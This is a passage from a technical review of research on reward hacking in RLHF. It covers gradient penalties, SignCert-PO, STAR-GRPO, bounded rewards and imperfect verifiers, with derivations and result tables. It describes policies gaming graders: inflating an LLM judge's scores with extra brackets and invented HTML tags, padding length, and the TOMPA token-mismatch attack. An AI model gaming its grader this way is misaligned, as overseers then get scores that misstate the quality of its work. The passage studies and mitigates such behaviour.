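J − γ‖∇J‖².

Here J is the policy's average score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is not the gradient of the score with respect to the text, which the Lipschitz estimates use. The argument that connects the two has three steps:

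1. The penalty favors flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the average score.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces sharp pairs. A sharp pair is two responses that are at most a distance δ apart but whose scores differ by more than K.
3. If the true reward changes slowly with distance, the score difference in a sharp pair must be wrong. A policy that produces fewer sharp pairs therefore avoids one source of error.

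The second step treats a response as a vector of continuous numbers, which the policy produces by adding normally distributed noise Z to a mean response. Suppose that shifting the mean by up to a distance D lowers the average score by at most ℓ, and that the score's gradient changes by at most c per unit of distance. The gradient at the mean response then has a length of at most

G = ℓ/D + cD/2 + c × (average length of Z).

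The score cannot be steep enough to produce a sharp pair within a radius r = (K/δ − G)/c of the mean. Any sharp pair must therefore have at least one response outside this radius, so the probability of a sharp pair is at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r).

For example, suppose the response is a single number, c = 1, K/δ = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If ℓ is 0.1, the best choice of D gives r = 0.47, and the probability of a sharp pair is at most about 4 in a million. If ℓ is 0.3, r falls to 0.15 and the upper bound on that probability rises to 29%.

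### The preference loss from sharp pairs

The third step compares the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of the policy's responses with the loss that the true reward would have. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the true reward and K is greater than Lδ, then

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P(sharp pair).

Suppose δ = 0.1, L = 1 and K = 2. The true rewards of two such responses differ by at most 0.1, so people would choose the better one at most 52.5% of the time. The reward model gives one of them a probability of more than 88.1% of being chosen. The excess loss is therefore at least 2 × (0.881 − 0.525)² ≈ 0.25 per sharp pair. If 10% of pairs are sharp, the average excess loss is at least 0.025, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for guessing.

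The bound is at most half the probability of a sharp pair. Many sharp pairs imply an inaccurate reward model, but a reward model can also be inaccurate without producing any, for example if it gives every response the same score.

The whole argument rests on several assumptions:

- **Continuous responses.** The policy adds noise of a fixed size to a mean response, whereas a language model chooses tokens.
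- **A flexible policy.** Small changes to the weights can move the mean response in any direction. The paper gives only an upper limit for D, so ℓ/D could still be large at a flat maximum.
- **A smooth proxy.** The score's gradient changes at a limited rate.
- **A Lipschitz true reward.** Nearby responses have similar quality. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this could violate the assumption.
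- **Bradley-Terry preferences.** People choose between responses as the model describes.

### Gradient, sharpness and loss over a training run

To test the connection in language models, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR task). They used a larger "gold" reward model as a substitute for the true reward. The gold model labeled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and the researchers could also use it to measure the smaller model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses.

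They used GRPO with reference resets, which regularly replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. After each reset, the gradient norm ‖∇J‖ spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient norm, the reward model's loss and the policy's sharpness all fell. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in average score across 32 random changes to the policy's weights. In a separate run with an LLM judge, the gradient norm rose when reward hacking began.

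These are correlations within training runs. All three quantities follow the cycle of resets, so they may share a cause, such as how fast the policy is changing. The policy gradient also shrinks when all responses to a prompt get similar scores, whether or not the scores are accurate.

The resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, as scored by the gold model, but left Qwen2.5-1.5B's nearly unchanged (82.5% and 82.0%). Lowering the KL penalty β without resets did not match the result, so the result also depends on the path that training takes. The ideal policy alone would not predict this difference, because each round multiplies its probabilities by e^(r/β), and i rounds therefore lead to the same ideal policy as a single round with a penalty of β/i.

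### Results with a gradient penalty

Computing the penalty's gradient requires a second backward pass. The training software calculates ∇J, takes a small trial step in that direction, calculates the gradient again on the same responses, and divides the difference between the two gradients by the step size. In one experiment, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

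The table compares Qwen2.5 models trained with different kinds of regularization. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it shows win rates against reference answers. For GSM8K, it shows accuracy after training with either an LLM judge or software that checks the final answer.

| Training | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | GSM8K with software, 0.5B | GSM8K with software, 1.5B |
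|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer and graded correctness from 1 to 5. Without regularization, policies learned to inflate its grades with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%.

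In the last two columns, answers are checked by software that brackets cannot fool, yet the gradient penalty still raised accuracy by 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points over training without regularization. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to unregularized policies tending to concentrate on easy rewards, such as correct formatting. In a similar experiment on the harder MATH problems, accuracy on the most difficult group fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000 without regularization, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with the penalty. Another possible explanation is that the penalty makes training more stable.

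With the judge, the penalty's benefit over no regularization was much larger, at 20.3 points for the smaller policy and 65.9 for the larger one. Most of this benefit therefore depends on a grader the policy can exploit. The experiment does not show that the exploited flaws were sharp, because nobody measured how much adding or removing the brackets changed the judge's grade for the same answer.

With the 1.5B policy on AlpacaFarm, results varied across three separately trained reward models. The gradient penalty did clearly better than the alternatives with the weaker reward models, but reference resets did slightly better with the strongest one.

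### Rewards that are flat and wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy reward may have flat but incorrect maxima. Gradient regularization could then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this and know of no proxy reward with this property.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every word, whatever the word is. Adding one word hardly changes the score, so responses of similar length get similar scores. But a policy can gain 5 points by adding 500 words. Once all its responses reach the length limit, small changes to its weights no longer change their length, so the reward is also flat around this maximum. A consistent preference for hedging could have the same effect.

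### How easily an advantage changes sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of sensitivity: how much the reward model itself would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign.

Most reward models calculate the score as w · h + b, where h is the network's last internal vector and w contains the weights of the final layer, or head. If h̄ is the average of h over a group of responses to one prompt, the advantage of response j without division by the standard deviation is

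A_j = w · (h_j − h̄).

Changing w by a vector u changes A_j by u · (h_j − h̄). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most ‖u‖ × ‖h_j − h̄‖, and it reaches that limit when u points along h_j − h̄. The smallest change to w that can bring the advantage to zero, beyond which its sign flips, therefore has length

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

Ono and colleagues call Δ_j the certified sign-preservation radius. A response with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 5 from the group's average vector has a radius of 0.1. Another response with an advantage of 2 and a distance of 100 has a radius of 0.02, so its sign is more fragile even though its advantage is larger.

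As a function of w, the advantage has a relative condition number of ‖w‖ × ‖h_j − h̄‖ / |A_j|, which equals ‖w‖ divided by the radius Δ_j. If ‖w‖ is 1, the condition numbers of the two advantages are 10 and 50.

The training method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with the least favorable value it could take if w changed by up to a distance ε:

A_j × (1 − ε/Δ_j).

With ε = 0.05, the first advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, but the second changes from 2 to −3. The method therefore reverses the sign of advantages whose radius is below ε and shrinks those with a larger radius. Developers set ε by choosing what share of responses in each batch should have a radius below it. The experiments used shares between 10% and 50%.

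The radius accounts only for changes to the head, and a smaller change spread over all the reward model's weights may also flip the sign. However, in a test with random changes to all the weights, the radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same. The radius also does not measure whether the sign is correct. If a reward model consistently overrates a response and the radius is large, SignCert-PO reinforces the response at nearly full strength.

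### SignCert-PO against ensembles and other methods

Ono and colleagues compare SignCert-PO with ordinary Dr. GRPO and three other remedies. UWO trains three reward models and penalizes responses on which they disagree. BSPO keeps the policy close to the kinds of response its starting policy produces. AdvPO lowers scores that are uncertain, with the uncertainty estimated from the reward model's training data. The table shows win rates against reference responses, as judged by a gold reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano.

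| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
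| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, although its lead was small in both settings with Qwen 3B. In the sixth, TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, it lost to BSPO by 12 points and did no better than Dr. GRPO. It also still needed the KL penalty. When the penalty's weight β was only 0.001, the true reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.

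Most of SignCert-PO's advantage over Dr. GRPO on Pythia 1B comes from avoiding a late decline. Dr. GRPO's win rate reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Stopping each run at its peak would have reduced the gap from 39 points to about 6, but developers may miss that point in practice.

More preference data helped about as much as SignCert-PO did. Training the reward model on five times as many comparisons raised Dr. GRPO's final win rate to 63.3%, in a single run. With 20 times as many, Dr. GRPO reached 64.1%, while SignCert-PO reached at most 56.1%. The amount of preference data may also explain why ordinary GRPO reached 62.2% in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with the same task, policy and gold reward model.

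A simpler version of SignCert-PO ignores the distance ‖h_j − h̄‖ and judges fragility by the size of the advantage alone. It reached 54.3% on Pythia 1B, a gain of 33 points over Dr. GRPO, compared with 39 for the full method. Most of the improvement therefore comes from treating responses with near-average scores as unreliable, and only about 6 points come from the additional information in the radius.

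Another result shows that an accurate reward model isn't enough for a good policy. On TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, raising the share of responses with a radius below ε from 10% to 50% increased the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses from 67.1% to 71.7%, but lowered the policy's win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%. Restricting a policy to the region where its reward model is reliable can also prevent it from finding better responses.

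The best setting on Pythia 1B was 40%, while 10% gave no improvement over Dr. GRPO. The researchers chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which developers cannot measure in ordinary training.

### Scoring each response twice

Sensitivity also shows up as a disagreement between two scores for the same response. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces a response's influence on training if its training score is much higher than a second score.

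The first test uses an attack called TOMPA, which sends a policy's token numbers to a reward model without translating them. The two models number their tokens differently, so the reward model scores a different sequence of tokens from the one the policy wrote. Training a policy on these scores with ordinary GRPO raised them from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 for reference answers, and lengthened responses to the limit of 2,048 tokens.

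STAR-GRPO instead raised the score of the properly translated text from 3.1 to 4.9. This comparison changes two things at once, because STAR-GRPO both trained on the translated text's score and weighted responses by the disagreement between the two scores. Ordinary GRPO without the weighting gained more on the translated text's score, 3.2 points instead of 1.8, and its responses were about half as long at the end of training. It also averaged the loss over tokens differently, and each method had only one run. The experiment gives no sign that the weighting helped once the reward model received the right text.

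The second test uses answers to medical questions. GPT-4o-mini gives each answer a training score from 0 to 1 according to a list of criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives a second score without the list. If D is the training score minus the second score, the response's weight is

w = exp(−2 × max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645)).

A response keeps its full weight up to a difference of about 0.16. The weight falls to 0.49 at a difference of 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.3.

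Tian and colleagues apply these weights before calculating the group's baseline. If seven responses score 0 and an overrated one scores 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.38 and 2.65. Multiplying the overrated response's advantage by 0.01 afterwards would shrink it to 0.03, but training would still make the other seven less likely. In STAR-GRPO, the overrated response also has little influence on the baseline, so the other seven advantages are at most about 0.001 in size.

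After training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, gave STAR-GRPO's answers an average score of 0.317, compared with 0.271 for GRPO. STAR-GRPO's training score was slightly lower, at 0.549 compared with 0.564. Less reward hacking would produce this pattern. But STAR-GRPO also used a second model's score for each answer, and its formula limits the size of every advantage. Tian and colleagues did not test whether averaging the second model's score with the training score would have worked as well.

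Disagreement between two judges also differs from sensitivity to a small change, because the judges may be using different standards. Tian and colleagues prove that if both judges overrate a response by the same amount, the difference between their scores does not reveal the error.

### Rewards with an upper limit

Limiting the reward that a very high score can earn reduces the gain from overrated responses without identifying them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score r with

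σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response from the starting policy. The new reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response is better than the old one, so raising the lead from 5 to 10 points adds only 0.007 to the reward.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores had a length-corrected win rate of 0.1% against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0. The policy trained with the new reward won 70.8%, and a policy trained on scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores so far, won 67.0%.

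Another bounded reward, which clipped scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, gave a win rate of 0%, although a fixed ceiling did reduce reward hacking. The clipping may have failed because both limits rise with the average, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by raising all its scores.

The improvement may have more to do with the critic than with sensitivity. Fu and colleagues found that large rewards made the critic's predictions unstable, and that the new reward helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The smaller effect could also arise because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If four responses score 8, 9, 10 and 11 points above the reference, their new rewards differ by less than 0.0004, but after the division their advantages range from −1.65 to 0.91.

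The paper's theoretical guarantee adds little because its limit on the variance of the total discounted reward is so high. The limit is 1/(1 − g)², where g is the discount rate. The experiments use a rate of 0.999, which gives a limit of one million.

Like SignCert-PO, the method helps mainly by preventing a decline late in training. Fu and colleagues report that it had only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. On Qwen3-4B-Base, training with raw scores did not collapse, and the new reward made little difference.

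### Imperfect graders that are good enough

Experiments with deliberately added errors suggest that graders with the same error rate can differ in how much reward hacking they cause. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using the share of passed tests as the reward. With probability p, they reversed all the test results for a whole group of responses, making a new random choice each time a problem came up.

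Without added errors, the trained model's average reward on 90 validation problems was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of this at error rates up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing the results turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. The average advantage over many such choices is

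(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 20%, this is 0.6A, so the average update still points in the right direction, ignoring clipping in the training algorithm.

The way errors combine also matters. Suppose that, for each group, the grader has a 20% chance of failing every passed test and an independent 20% chance of passing every failed one. The advantages then keep their signs in 64% of groups, disappear in 32% and reverse in 4%. Their average is again 0.6A at the same error rate, but far fewer groups are reversed. Errors that affect responses separately can change the ranking within a group. At an error rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.883 when whole groups were reversed, 0.863 when all the results of individual responses were reversed, and 0.852 when individual test results were reversed.

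Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with LLM judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. This resembles reward hacking, although the judge's scores came from the training problems and the true reward from the validation problems. They did only one run with each judge, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

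A policy cannot learn to exploit errors that occur at random. If a grader misjudges each answer with a probability of 20%, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0.2, however the policy words them, so being correct is still the best strategy. Another grader might be right about every answer except that it accepts any with extra brackets. If one in 1,000 of the initial responses contains such brackets, this grader's error rate is at most 0.1%. But adding brackets always earns 1, while a policy that solves 80% of problems without them earns 0.8 on average.

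The direction of a score change therefore matters in sensitivity tests, as well as its size. An LLM judge whose verdicts vary between identical calls may slow down training without giving the policy anything to exploit. An edit that raises the score every time, even slightly, is more dangerous if the policy can learn to make it. Plesner and colleagues did not test such persistent errors in their controlled experiments.

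### Isolating the effect of sensitivity

All these remedies change the optimization as well as the policy's exposure to sensitive scores, so their success does not show that sensitivity caused the reward hacking. Retraining the reward model is more direct but has the same problem, because the paraphrase training in *reWordBench* and the adversarial training in Adv-RM also changed the model's accuracy.

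A more decisive experiment would compare reward models that differ in sensitivity but not in accuracy. Researchers could train two reward models on the same comparisons, one of them with an added penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. They would then choose versions with equal score variance and equal accuracy on new responses from the starting policy. Finally, they would train several policies with each reward model, using the same algorithm and settings, and compare the policies' true reward at equal KL divergence from the starting policy.

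If sensitivity causes reward hacking, the true reward should decline sooner for policies trained with the more sensitive reward model, and those policies should learn the wording changes that raised its scores in tests before training. If the true reward declines at the same point for both groups of policies, sensitivity is more likely a side effect of inaccuracy. Training with a third reward model that has a smooth, consistent preference for length would show how much reward hacking can occur without sharp changes in score.
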